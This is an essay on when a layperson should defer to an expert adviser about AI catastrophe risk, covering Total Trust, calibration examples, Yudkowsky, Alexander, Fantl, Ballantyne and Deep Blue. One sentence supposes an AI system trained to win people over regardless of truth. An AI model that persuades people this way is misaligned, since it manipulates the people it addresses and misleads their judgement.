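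An adviser who would probably beat a layperson in a forecasting contest may still be too confident for her to let him make every decision. In one of the paper's examples, a person expects the expert to get a better Brier score than hers on every claim. But if she learned that the expert was at least 90% confident of a certain claim, she would be only 80% confident of it. If a decision required 85% confidence, the expert would go ahead against her wishes. Some philosophers think the Brier score is the only reasonable measure of accuracy. If they are right, expecting someone to be more accurate is not enough for Total Trust.

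The paper also works out what Total Trust requires of both people's opinions. Hers must be an average of the opinions she thinks the expert might have, though the weights need not match how likely she thinks each one is. So if she is at 10% but certain that he will say at least 50%, she doesn't totally trust him. If the expert doubts that he is the expert, his credence must lie between what he would think if he were sure and what the other people he might defer to think, though it may equal either. So an adviser on AI risk who says "I think it's likely, but people I respect disagree, so I've come down a bit" can still deserve Total Trust.

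### Alice the forecaster

*Local Trust*, a post in a series on this theory called *Deference and Delegation*, gives an example in which the listener prefers the expert's judgement to her own without copying it. Alice forecasts whether it will rain tomorrow, and her credence is always 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. Over 60 typical days, this is what the listener expects:

| Alice's credence in rain | Days | Rainy days | How often it rains |
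|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 75% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 25% | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 0% | 12 | 0 | 0% |

It rains on 24 of the 60 days, so the listener starts with a 40% credence in rain. When Alice says 75%, the listener moves to 70%, because Alice is slightly overconfident on those days. The listener therefore violates Reflection, which requires 75%, but still satisfies Total Trust about rain. Alice is at least 75% confident on 24 days, and it rains on 18 of them, which is exactly 75%. She is at most 25% confident on the other 36 days, and it rains on 6 of them, or about 17%.

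Suppose the listener can bet on rain each day, winning $28 if it rains and losing $72 if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72%. There are three ways she could decide:

- On her own 40%, she never bets and makes nothing.
- If Alice decides, she bets on the 24 days when Alice says 75% or more. She wins 18 times and loses 6 times, for a profit of $72.
- If she hears Alice's forecast and then uses her own updated credence, she bets only on the 4 days when Alice is certain, for a profit of $112.

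The odds in this example are chosen to expose Alice's overconfidence, but she still does better than the listener would alone. At slightly worse odds, where the bet needs a 75% chance of rain to break even, Alice would only break even, but there is no bet on rain where the listener should expect to do better with her original 40%. The listener does best by hearing the forecast and adjusting it. If she can't, perhaps because the decision has to be made while she is asleep, she should let Alice decide.

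A reader of the post asked whether this means the listener knows more than Alice about Alice's calibration, that is, how well Alice's stated credences match how often it rains. The reply was that the listener does, because Alice is an expert on rain but not on her own reliability. In a more extreme case, the listener starts at 50% and Alice's credence will be either 60% or 40%. The listener becomes certain of rain if Alice says 60%, and certain of no rain if Alice says 40%. The listener thinks Alice is badly underconfident, but would still much rather bet on Alice's figures than on the listener's own 50%.

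Preemption doesn't allow this correction. A preemptionist who learned that Alice was at 75% would move to 75% and lose money on bets that break even at a 72% chance of rain. He could fairly object that his knowledge of Alice's record is not one of the reasons about rain that preemption displaces. But then he adopts Alice's credence corrected by what he knows about her, rather than her credence itself, and the total-evidence view recommends the same thing.

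### Trust limited to certain questions

Most experts deserve deference on only a few questions. The United States National Weather Service is very good at predicting rain, but *Local Trust* points out that people should probably ignore it if it started forecasting Nvidia's share price ten years ahead. Total Trust can also be limited to particular questions. You totally trust someone about a question if the rule holds for every quantity that depends only on the answer to that question.

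This limit explains how Alice can deserve Total Trust when the listener doesn't copy her. The listener trusts Alice about rain, but not about how reliable Alice's own forecasts are. If an expert has no doubts about her own expertise, totally trusting her about everything, including bets that depend on what she herself says, would mean adopting her exact credences. Suppose the $28 bet is called off unless Alice's credence is exactly 75%. Alice would take it, because at 75% she expects to gain $3. But it rains on only 14 of the 20 days when her credence is 75%, so the listener expects to lose $2 each time.

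The mathematics of limited trust is less complete. Dorst and colleagues prove that totally trusting someone's estimates of a single quantity is equivalent to expecting those estimates to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure. They also prove that anyone who would let an expert make all their decisions about a question must totally trust the expert on that question. They believe the reverse is also true, but had not proved it as of 2021.

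For AI risk, the limits matter more than this gap in the proofs, because few advisers are experts on everything that an estimate of catastrophe depends on. Suppose the adviser puts the chance that someone will build a powerful AI system with dangerous goals at 50%, and the chance that nobody would then stop it in time at 90%, which gives a 45% chance of catastrophe by this route. The layperson may accept his 50%, since he has studied how AI systems learn. But if she has worked in government for 20 years and thinks the chance that nobody would stop it is only 20%, her estimate of catastrophe is 10%, even though she deferred to him on the question he has studied.

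To do this, she needs him to break his estimate into parts. If he gives her only the 45%, she can't tell how much comes from his expertise and how much from his guesses about politics. An adviser who can't explain his whole argument to a layperson can usually still give her two or three numbers.

### Handing over a decision without the reasoning

Like the likelihood ratio, Total Trust makes no use of the expert's reasons. A layperson can therefore rationally let an adviser's judgement settle a decision about AI even if she could not have predicted his argument and can't reproduce it.

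But the theory describes the layperson's opinion of the adviser, which may be wrong. According to the reply about Alice in the comments on *Local Trust*, Alice's actual calibration doesn't settle whether the conditions for trust hold, because they depend on how the listener would respond to Alice's credences. Someone raised among white supremacists, as in Lackey's objection to preemption, could totally trust their leaders and satisfy every condition in the paper. The theorems would then correctly imply that, by her own lights, she should let the leaders decide, but they wouldn't show that her view of the leaders was mistaken.

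Total Trust also requires much more than learning from someone. In the worked example at the start, the adviser's warning raised the layperson's credence from 10% to only 25%. Suppose that whenever he warns, his own credence is 60%. She doesn't totally trust him, because learning that he is at 60% still leaves her well below 60%.

She would also be right not to let him decide. Suppose taking a precaution means giving up 4 units of value and would prevent a loss of 10, so it is worth taking at any credence above 40%. In 1,000 situations like hers, he would take it all 360 times he warns, giving up 1,440 units to prevent a loss of 900. She would do better by never taking it, as she would if she relied on her own credence of 10%. His warning is still good evidence, because it raises her credence to 25%, and she should then take precautions that require giving up less, including some she would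 have refused at 10%.

For her to trust his 60%, at least 60% of his warnings would have to be right. If he still catches 90 real catastrophes out of 100, he can raise no more than 60 false alarms in the other 900 cases, a rate of under 7% instead of 30%. The layperson may well find out whether her adviser is brilliant and well informed, but she can't infer from those facts alone whether his false-alarm rate is closer to 7% or to 30%.

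## The case for relying on your own judgement

A layperson who can't tell whether her adviser's false-alarm rate is closer to 7% or 30% may decide to ignore his opinion and rely on her own. Hardly anyone defends doing this on every question. Modern defences are narrower, and they give her different reasons for resisting the adviser, some of which conflict with each other.

### When a whole field can be wrong

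Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) attacks epistemic modesty, the view that Lewis defends. It argues, among other things, that nobody can be modest consistently. Yudkowsky once debated a man who thought that people should treat their own brains as one unreliable signal among many, and asked him why he didn't believe in God, as most people do. The man refused to adopt the majority's belief. But in refusing, he was trusting his own reasoning about when to be modest, so he can't object when Yudkowsky does the same about physics. He could reply that only scientists' opinions count on religion, but a believer could equally say that only priests' do.

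Yudkowsky also compares modesty to a mistake about dreaming. He roughly estimates that a third of the moments in which people think they are awake are dreams. Someone who considered only that she thinks she is awake would therefore put her chance of dreaming at about 33%. But if she is awake, she has evidence that a dreamer lacks, and she should use it. He thinks modest people make the same mistake when they reason "I believe I'm a good judge, but so does every crank" and ignore whatever distinguishes them from cranks, such as years of practice at correcting known biases.

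These arguments work well against Hal Finney, a software developer. *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the book's opening chapter, quotes him as preferring the majority's view to his own on most matters. The arguments work less well against Lewis, who defers only to people at least as well placed as he is, though he still has to decide who those people are. Yudkowsky is right that modesty always depends on some judgement of one's own, but this doesn't settle how often a layperson should overrule people who know more than she does.

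Yudkowsky looks at incentives to decide when to trust his own judgement over that of experts. He would never bet that he had spotted a mispriced share in a large company. Thousands of well-trained people compete to price such shares, and they soon learn whether they were right. Anyone who finds an error can make a fortune by trading on it, which also corrects the price. He did, however, believe that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and that this was costing the country trillions of dollars. The bank's governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and no outsider could make money by correcting their policy, so a mistake could last for years. He therefore saw nothing arrogant in a non-economist concluding that the bank was wrong.

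He reasoned the same way about his wife's severe winter depression. A small lightbox hadn't helped her, but sunlight in Chile had, so he hung 130 LED bulbs in their home for about $600, although he could find no published study of the idea. That winter her symptoms mostly went away. One case is weak evidence, but the experiment was cheap and he had a result within months.

The Japanese example is weaker than it looks. The Bank of Japan began creating far more money in 2013, and Yudkowsky treats the growth that followed as a sign that he had been right. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* argues that the example is mistaken and that this undermines a key point of the book. One could reply that the bank never produced the sustained inflation he wanted, but that would mean nobody has tested his advice, so the example still couldn't show that he knew better than the bank.

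In the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis points out that Yudkowsky needs to show both that experts are often so badly placed that a careful outsider could do better, and that the outsider can reliably tell when this is the case. The second claim is much harder to establish. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky warns that sloppy reasoners will find a broken system wherever they look for one, and will use it to dismiss what physicists say about the Higgs boson.

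People on every side of the AI risk debate have poor incentives to be accurate. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, forecasters get no quick feedback on that question, and AI companies make money by building the systems that may be dangerous. So the experts could easily be wrong. But the alarmed adviser gets no quick feedback either, and his warnings may bring him attention. Bad incentives make errors more likely, but we can't infer from them whether the risk is being overestimated or underestimated.

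Yudkowsky doesn't reject all deference. He once spent two months writing a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs (time or money they can't get back). His colleague Anna Salamon had heard his reasons and still thought they should improvise a lesson with volunteers instead. The script failed badly. He concluded that he was no better than Salamon at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and he became reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. A layperson whose adviser had proved them wrong in this way would have the same reason to defer to that adviser. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* shows that people disagree about whether Yudkowsky has earned such deference from his own readers.

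### When to ignore a convincing argument

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls reading *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history, when he was young. He found it so convincing that he could barely be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed devastating, but then the replies won him back. After several more rounds, he stopped going back and forth only when he read other cranks, who also persuaded him even though their theories contradicted one another. For example, Noah's Flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the archaeology professors without weighing the arguments.

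If a false argument would convince a layperson as often as a true one, the likelihood ratio is 1, and being convinced should not change her credence. Suppose a skilled advocate's book has a 95% chance of convincing her that AI will cause a catastrophe if it will, and a 90% chance if it won't. Being convinced then raises her odds by a factor of less than 1.06, so her credence should rise only from 10% to about 10.5%, however certain she feels when she finishes the book.

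Alexander's advice conflicts with Yudkowsky's, although people sometimes group them together as defenders of thinking for yourself. Alexander's argument is a reason to be moved less by the kind of reasoning that Yudkowsky wants people to do more of. Suppose the layperson reads a detailed new argument that catastrophe is almost certain, and most AI researchers reject it. Yudkowsky would want her to examine the argument and, if it holds up, believe it despite the researchers. Alexander would want her to admit that it sounds right but keep her estimate at 10%.

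Which advice suits her depends on whether she can tell good arguments from bad ones in this field. Alexander's experience with the cranks suggests a way to find out. She can read the best case that AI will kill everyone and then the best case that it won't. If each one persuades her while she is reading it, she should give very little weight to finding an argument persuasive. If she finds a weak point on her own and then learns that people on both sides accept it as one, she has some reason to trust her own judgement.

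Alexander applies his rule only to some questions. He says he trusts his own reason in most cases, and AI is apparently one of them. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he gives his own forecast of when AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs: a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

He also admits that people who ignore every strange-sounding argument will keep whatever beliefs they grew up with, including astrology if they grew up among astrologers. A society made up entirely of such people would never discover that something basic was wrong. He is still glad that most people have the habit, because clever arguments can also lead to terrible acts. He suspects that some well-educated terrorists had never learned to distrust an argument they couldn't answer. People who ignore odd arguments will be among the last to notice if AI is dangerous, but they will also be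 the hardest to talk into something drastic if it isn't.

His reasoning applies to the adviser's argument but not to the adviser's opinion. Even if the layperson learns nothing from finding the argument persuasive, the adviser's warning is still evidence.

### Knowing that an argument misleads

A pupil who can't find the division by zero in the school proof that 2 = 1 still knows that the proof is wrong. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends a much more general claim in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). He thinks that a person who finds no flaw in a relevant counterargument can sometimes refuse to be moved by it and still know what she knew before. She doesn't always have to become less confident, either.

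Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, accepts this much. His example is an article by industry-funded scientists who argue that nobody has shown that smoking causes cancer. A reader may follow the whole article, fail to find the mistake, and still know that smoking causes cancer.

Fantl and Ballantyne disagree about why an amateur can dismiss the article. Fantl thinks that being an amateur helps. If a statistician finds no flaw in the article, that is evidence that there isn't one, because she would probably have spotted it. An amateur would probably find no flaw either way, so her failure to find one is only weak evidence. Fantl adds that the amateur doesn't need to know what the experts think, because feeling that a claim is obvious is sometimes enough for knowledge. Ballantyne thinks that she can dismiss the article because she knows about the scientific consensus and the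 authors' likely bias.

He has two doubts about the amateur. First, a sense of what is obvious is reliable only if enough of the relevant facts have shaped it, and on a specialised subject too few have shaped hers, so if she turns out to be right, she was lucky. Second, she can see that if she had become an expert and still found the argument flawless, she would have had to change her mind at least a little. It seems odd that she can keep her belief unchanged only because she didn't do that work.

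The doubt about obviousness is the better one. A woman who hasn't opened a letter needn't believe what she would believe if she had opened it and found bad news. Similarly, the amateur doesn't know that she would have found the argument flawless as an expert, since she might have seen the mistake at once. Fantl is right that her inexperience weakens the evidence against her belief. But it usually weakens the belief too, unless she got it from people who know the subject, in which case their expertise protects it.

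This makes Fantl's argument strong for smoking and weak for AI risk. The layperson who puts catastrophe at 10% doesn't claim to know that it won't happen, so she has no such knowledge to protect. Someone who finds the idea absurd may think she does know, but she has never met a machine more capable than people at everything, so she has had no experience from which to learn what such machines would do. Ballantyne also observes that people often can't tell whether they know something or merely think they do. Anyone who follows a rule for protecting her knowledge will therefore also protect some of her mistakes.

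### What borrowed opinions do to plans and groups

*Dangers of deference* (2022) argues that deferring to the adviser would cause trouble even if he were right about everything, although it grants that deferring often makes sense.

A copied conclusion comes without the reasoning behind it. If the layperson adopts only the adviser's 60%, she doesn't know whether he fears careless companies, a flaw in how engineers train AI systems, or a race between governments, so she can't tell whether to support stricter testing or an international treaty. When a company publishes a new safety result, she can't tell whether to raise or lower the 60%. She may also stop looking for such results, because she will believe whatever he believes anyway. She may find it hard to keep working on a plan when she can't see why it is a good one.

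Other problems arise when many people defer at once. Listeners treat each follower's opinion as separate evidence, so they count one person's view several times. Everyone tries the same approach and neglects others that might have worked. Followers may also copy opinions that the adviser only appears to hold, perhaps because he softens his views in public. If money then goes to whatever the followers favour, hype and fraud can attract it too. These problems get worse when people choose an adviser because he already has a large following.

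A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes an unpublished simulation in which deference helps individuals but harms the group. Members of a crowd guess a cow's weight one after another, each combining their own observation with the average of the guesses so far. The more they rely on the average, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight. Yet individual guesses are generally most accurate when the average makes up about 78% of each guess, though the exact figure depends on the model's assumptions. If the others rely on the average less than that, any one person does best by repeating it. That person gets a good answer but adds no new information for those who guess later.

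So the social argument gives the layperson a reason to keep thinking about the question, partly for other people's benefit, but it doesn't show that her own 10% is more accurate than the adviser's 60%. It would also help to get the adviser to break his estimate into parts, because she could then see which news should change it.

### Does a student need her own AI timeline?

A student in 2026 is choosing between a five-year doctorate and a job in AI safety. Her choice seems to depend on her AI timeline, which is how soon she expects AI that can do most human work. Should she adopt someone else's date or work out her own?

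Nobody could form a view of AI risk entirely from scratch. A person who tried would have to learn machine learning, build her own model of how computing power turns into ability, and ignore every published forecast. She also has to decide about vaccines, pensions and many other things, and can't become an expert on them all. One commenter on *Dangers of deference* replies that deferring is hugely more efficient and probably more accurate too, as long as one defers to mainstream thinkers and not to contrarians.

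If she takes the more realistic course of reading other people's forecasts and judging the arguments, she has to choose whom to read. She will probably choose people whom others have recommended, which is already deference. Yudkowsky also deferred on Japan's monetary policy. He read economics blogs and decided which authors to trust, rather than working out a policy himself.

Even if she copies someone else's date, she has to judge which one to copy, because a forecasting site, the head of an AI company and a typical computer science professor may give her three different dates. She has to decide whether a good forecasting record matters more than inside information or technical knowledge. Yudkowsky's question about incentives is useful here, since the head of a company can raise money by promising fast progress. Alexander's test also helps. If the forecasts of fast and slow progress each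 convince her in turn, she shouldn't rearrange her life around whichever she read last.

Whichever date a student adopts, it is more useful to her if she knows what it is based on. Alexander bases his forecast partly on a graph of the length of tasks AI can complete, made by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Knowing this, she can lengthen her timeline if task length starts growing more slowly. She would not know to do this if she had copied only "50% by 2034".

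She may not need a date. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that timelines get far more attention than they deserve, and that someone who changes her strategy with every new AI model should probably look for a more robust one. Suppose the doctorate is the better choice as long as the chance of such AI within five years is below 60%. If the forecasters she respects say 20%, 35% and 50%, all three forecasts favour the doctorate, and she can stop reading. If one of them says 80%, their disagreement matters. Even then, choosing a doctorate that she could leave after two years with a master's degree might help her more than spending another month on forecasts.

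This doesn't work for someone whose job is to forecast when powerful AI will arrive. Another commenter on *Dangers of deference* suggests that researchers should defer mainly about what is worth investigating. When someone they trust holds a surprising view, they should investigate the same things that person did, using their own judgement throughout. The student can do the same on the few questions that would change her choice, and defer on the rest.

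### Reporting two credences

People can get much of the benefit of both deference and independence by tracking two figures, their independent impression and their credence after considering what others think. An independent impression is what a person would believe from her own reading of the evidence alone. In the example at the start, the layperson's impression is 10%, and her credence after hearing the adviser is 25%. She should act on the 25%, but when someone asks for her opinion, she can give both numbers and explain the difference.

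Lewis supports this, although he defends a strong form of modesty. He thinks it is usually more helpful to publish the impression, and that the combined figure is mostly for private use. Suppose Adam's impression is 0.8, and Beatrice and Charlie each have an impression of 0.4. Beatrice has moved to 0.6 out of respect for Adam, and reports only that figure. When Charlie averages the three figures, he gets 0.6 instead of about 0.53, because he has unknowingly counted part of Adam's opinion twice. He could have avoided this if Beatrice had also told him her 0.4.

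With two figures, the layperson can follow an argument wherever it leads, as Yudkowsky wants, without staking her savings on it. She can also keep revising her impression as evidence comes in, even if she mostly acts on the adviser's word. But she has to be careful about how others use the numbers, because a journalist who quotes only her 10% will make her sound less worried than she is.

Your own judgement is also hard to separate from deference. In a discussion of *Broad timelines*, a commenter says they usually give probabilities close to their non-deferring view, to avoid a cascade of people copying one another. But they admit the two are hard to disentangle, because their views grew out of conversations with many other people. The layperson probably formed her 10% estimate in a similar way. She may have absorbed it from newspapers and friends, some of whom got their views from the same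 few thinkers.

Some people have no impression worth reporting. If every argument about AI convinces the layperson, her own estimate will mostly reflect what she read last. She would do better to say that she is relying on an adviser's estimate, and to name him, so that a listener who has already heard from him doesn't count his estimate twice.

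## Whether an unpredictable argument is a reason for distrust

People who are better than us at something often surprise us. This weakens one reason a layperson may have for distrusting an argument about AI, which is that she could not have predicted it. She may think that if catastrophe were really likely, she would already have had some inkling of why. Chess is a good place to study such surprises because every game has a result, so we can check whether the surprising player won.

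### Why you can't predict a stronger player

Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. If you could predict the move it would make in each position, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move yourself. You can't play that well, so you can't predict every move.

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, turns this into a general rule. In domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict exactly what more intelligent ones will do. The rule is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a human with artificially increased intelligence. His editor rejected it and told him nobody could write it.

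The principle is consistent with guessing some of Deep Blue's moves, such as recapturing a queen, and you may understand a stranger move once someone explains it. A commenter on the Arbital page points out that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its calculations by hand. That is true, but it would take an absurdly long time, and the principle is about what you can predict without doing those calculations.

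If a layperson could predict everything her adviser would say about AI risk, she could reason about it as well as he does. She should therefore expect a more capable adviser to surprise her, and the surprise is not a reason to distrust him.

An unpredictable argument is no reason to trust the adviser either. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a less competent agent can also be unpredictable, if it searches among possibilities that people find hard to handle. A crank's theory of the pyramids can be as hard to foresee as Einstein's theory of gravity. If a layperson would be surprised by nine in ten of an adviser's sound arguments and nine in ten of his unsound ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and her surprise is not evidence of whether an argument is sound.

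Unsound arguments may be somewhat harder to foresee than sound ones, because reasoning can go wrong in many ways. Suppose 95% of unsound arguments would surprise her, compared with 80% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.84, so surprise would lower a 25% credence that an argument is sound to about 22%. Unpredictability is therefore at most a weak reason for distrust. She shouldn't lower her credence even this much if she judged the adviser's reliability from a record that already includes surprising arguments.

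### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

We can often predict a result without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines that he is in an unfamiliar city and a friend is driving him to the airport. He can't tell whether the friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. A commenter gives the example of a thermostat. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature next week, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

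Your confidence that Deep Blue would beat you doesn't come from knowing its individual moves. Imagine a chess player called RandomBlue. Before each of its moves, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue would be to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks one at random using your probabilities. If you gave a knight move 30%, RandomBlue plays it 30% of the time. Your forecast of RandomBlue's next move is therefore identical to your forecast of Deep Blue's, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a good chance of beating RandomBlue.

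A simplified game shows how both forecasts can be right. Each position has ten sensible-looking moves. One wins and the other nine lose, but you can't tell them apart, so you give each a 10% chance. Deep Blue always finds the winning move.

| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Your probability for each move | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that it picks the winning move | 100% | 10% |
| Chance that it does so in three positions running | 100% | 0.1% |

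Deep Blue's choice depends on which move wins, while RandomBlue's depends only on your list. Your forecasts of single moves can't reflect this difference because you don't know which move wins. A player who could calculate every continuation would know the winning move and make different forecasts for the two opponents.

The difference also affects what you should think after a surprise. The real Deep Blue made mistakes, so suppose it finds the best of 26 legal moves 95% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 25 at random. You think one odd-looking move has only a 2% chance of being the best. Out of 100,000 positions like this, the odd move is best in 2,000, and Deep Blue plays it in 1,900 of them. In the other 98,000, it plays the odd move by mistake 196 times. So once Deep Blue plays it, the chance that it is the best move rises from 2% to about 91% (1,900 ÷ 2,096).

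RandomBlue plays the strange move just as often, but regardless of whether it is good. Seeing RandomBlue play it therefore gives you no reason to change your 2% estimate that it is the best move.

In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky writes that the more a better player's move surprises him, the surer he is that he will lose. A commenter replies that an opponent who moves at random would surprise him too, but each surprise would make him surer that he will win. Both are right. A surprising move mostly reinforces what you already believed about your opponent, so you need some other way to find out how good the opponent is.

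Even Kasparov may have mistaken a random move for a deep plan. Near the end of the first game in 1997, Deep Blue made a move that nobody could explain. Andy Boyd, of the University of Houston, reports Nate Silver's view that Kasparov took the move as a sign of superior intelligence and that it badly shook his confidence. *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, in The Conversation, gives the account of one of Deep Blue's designers, who said that a glitch had stopped the computer from selecting any of the moves it had analysed, so it made a random one. For that one move, Deep Blue was playing worse than RandomBlue.

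Kasparov won that game but resigned the second. His fans analysed it that night and found that he could have drawn (UALR Public Radio, 2014). Two of the moves that had astonished him earlier in that game were so strong that he suspected a human grandmaster of helping the machine. But one of its last moves was a mistake, and he resigned without finding the reply that would have saved him. We can only speculate about how much the glitch contributed to his resignation, as The Conversation says. Still, it would have been reasonable for him to doubt the odd move in the first game, since he had beaten Deep Blue 4–2 the year before.

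How much to update depends heavily on how often the surprising player is right. If Deep Blue found the best move only half the time, the odd move would have about a 34% chance of being best after Deep Blue played it, instead of 91%.

### From moves to arguments

Yudkowsky says that to be confident his friend will get him to the airport, he must know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. If any of these were missing, the unfamiliar turns would be worrying. A layperson needs to know similar things about her adviser before she trusts an argument she can't follow.

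The adviser's aim is the hardest to establish. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would play to win because they had written it to choose the moves with the best prospects. An adviser's ability makes him more likely to achieve his aim, whether that is to find the truth or to persuade the layperson regardless of the truth. A gifted barrister's unexpected argument will probably move the jury, but it does not make the client any more likely to be innocent. The same would be true of an argument from an AI system trained to win people over.

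Many advisers want both to find the truth and to persuade people of it. One might spend ten years honestly trying to work out how dangerous AI is, then write a book using whichever arguments readers find most persuasive. His conclusion may deserve a good deal of weight, even if the book's persuasiveness is very little evidence for it.

She also needs evidence of his ability, which in chess comes from results. Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better player than another grandmaster, whom he calls Mr. G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to predict different moves for the two players, because he can only guess the best move and predict that for both. His belief amounts to a forecast that Kasparov will beat Mr. G. One commenter adds that Kasparov's record of beating ordinary masters justifies this forecast.

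An adviser on AI risk has no such record on catastrophes. He may have made good forecasts about which tasks AI systems could do by a certain date, and this is some evidence of ability, just as a high score on chess puzzles is some evidence that a stranger will play well. The layperson would also find it harder to learn that she had overrated him than to learn that she had overrated a chess player, which would take only hours. She could overrate an alarmed adviser for decades, as long as he says that the catastrophe is still to come. If she overrates a reassuring adviser, she may not find out until it is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

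Finally, the subject must be rich enough to contain good reasons that the layperson hasn't thought of. Noughts and crosses is too simple for that. Arbital points out that even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy, so a surprising move can't be part of a brilliant plan. Similarly, if the adviser said that 7 × 8 was 54, the layperson would not assume he had a good reason that she had missed.

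AI risk is at the other extreme. Arbital gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. He would understand a plan to bring in cold river water, but he would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because he wouldn't know the facts that make it work. An argument about future AI could also depend on facts the layperson doesn't know, so he might not see its merit even after hearing it.

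However, a rich subject also allows more bad arguments that look good. Deep Blue could check a promising idea by calculating what would happen next. An adviser reasoning about machines that don't exist yet mostly can't do that, so he may accept some of the same bad arguments as everyone else.

The comparison with Deep Blue only partly supports the adviser. AI risk is certainly rich enough for him to have seen something the layperson missed, and she may have good reason to think he is honest. But without scored results, she can't tell whether he is more like the Deep Blue that finds the best move 95% of the time or the one that finds it half the time. In the chess example, that was the difference between 91% and 34%.

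### Evidence you know about but haven't seen

The layperson knows that the adviser has an argument, but not what it is. Philosophers call evidence that a person lacks "unpossessed evidence", and Ballantyne argues that knowing such evidence exists can make it irrational to keep a belief. In one of his examples, Sammy believes that free will is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens. Years ago, she studied a dozen articles and a couple of books on the question. In the library, she notices several dozen more books, some of which argue against her view. Should she still hold it?

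Ballantyne gives three arguments for doubt. They all concern defeaters, the facts that would make a belief unreasonable.

- The meta-defeater argument treats the existence of a defeater as a defeater itself. Sammy has evidence that, for someone who had read only the books against her view, it would be unreasonable to hold it. That counts against her holding it too.
- The overlooked defeater argument says that since she has read so little, she has very probably missed something that would defeat her belief.
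- The doubtful fairness argument compares evidence to an opinion poll. A sample is fair if every possible sample of that size was equally likely to be chosen. Sammy has no reason to think that her reading was a fair sample of what there is to read, so she shouldn't rely on it.

One critic of Ballantyne rejects all three arguments and says the meta-defeater argument proves too much. Someone who believes that government deficits are dangerous might change his mind after hearing a strong objection, then hear a strong objection to his new view. He may well be confused, but he hasn't learned that nobody could have good evidence either way.

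The overlooked defeater argument works only if the unread evidence probably contains a defeater, and the amount of unread evidence doesn't show that it does. Isa, a philosopher, knows that heavy smoking is linked to lung disease. She has read almost none of the medical research, but she has no reason to think it would prove her wrong.

On fairness, the reply is that a random sample is a poor way to learn about free will. It would leave Sammy with a dozen mostly forgettable articles, and she would do better to read a dozen classics recommended by specialists who disagree with one another. This is right about random samples, but a version of Ballantyne's worry still applies. If a layperson's entire reading list on AI came from one thinker's admirers, or from a company that sells AI, she has good reason to think that someone left out the best objections.

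The critic then offers a better argument for doubt, which depends on who has the evidence. Pat, a precocious sixteen-year-old, spends months studying a book by the psychologist B. F. Skinner and becomes a convinced behaviourist. She then hears that Noam Chomsky's criticisms of behaviourism have convinced some psychologists and linguists, but she doesn't know what the criticisms are. Even so, she can no longer take behaviourism for granted, because Chomsky has a reasonable chance of judging the evidence correctly. By contrast, a man who finds a Victorian book arguing that the earth is flat can leave it unread.

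Pat can't reply that Chomsky must be wrong because behaviourism is true. She needs a separate reason to dismiss him, such as a reliable source who says his criticisms fail. Having always answered objections before wouldn't be enough, unless she had answered many and had reason to think his were similar. Someone who has rebutted a dozen popular articles about killer robots is in Pat's position when she learns that a careful researcher has a case she hasn't read.

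This argument is convincing, but it shows only that Pat shouldn't treat the question as settled. It applies equally to people who are certain that AI will kill everyone and people who are certain that it won't. The layperson, with her credence of 10%, already treats the question as open, so the argument doesn't help her decide what to do. For that, she still needs to know how reliable the adviser is.

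### Evidence you don't know about

Some philosophers think that evidence can count against a person who doesn't know it exists. They often cite cases from Gilbert Harman. Madison's *On Social Defeat* discusses one in which a political leader is assassinated and his associates, fearing a coup, announce on television that he survived. Jill misses the broadcast but reads the true story in a newspaper, whose reporter had phoned it in before the announcement. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but Harman says she doesn't know the leader is dead, because everyone around her has heard the denials.

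Harman thought that the denials could deprive Jill of knowledge while her belief stayed justified. Goldberg (2024), in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, argues against this middle position. He thinks the denials either have no bearing on what Jill knows or take away her knowledge by making her belief unjustified. If they have no bearing, someone has to explain why so many people feel that she doesn't know. The second option requires what Goldberg calls normative defeat, in which information counts against a belief because other people are entitled to expect the believer to have it. Most philosophers reject normative defeat.

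Madison thinks Jill may know. Jill was lucky to pick up that newspaper, but given what she read, it was no accident that she got the truth. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* also resists normative defeat, and tries to explain such cases while keeping evidentialism, the view that what a person should believe depends only on the evidence she has.

The layperson doesn't need this dispute to be resolved. Unlike Jill, who has no idea that the denials exist, she knows that her adviser has an argument, so its existence is part of her evidence on any of these views. The dispute matters more for someone who avoids hearing the argument. Madison repeats an example from Hilary Kornblith in which a young physicist, eager for praise, pays no attention when a senior colleague raises a devastating objection to his paper. Kornblith thinks the physicist's continued belief is unjustified, even though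 he never took in the objection. An AI executive who leaves the room whenever someone mentions risk would be open to the same criticism.

Harman's case also shows that evidence a person hasn't seen can be misleading. If Jill had seen the broadcast, she would have known more about what people were saying but been further from the truth.
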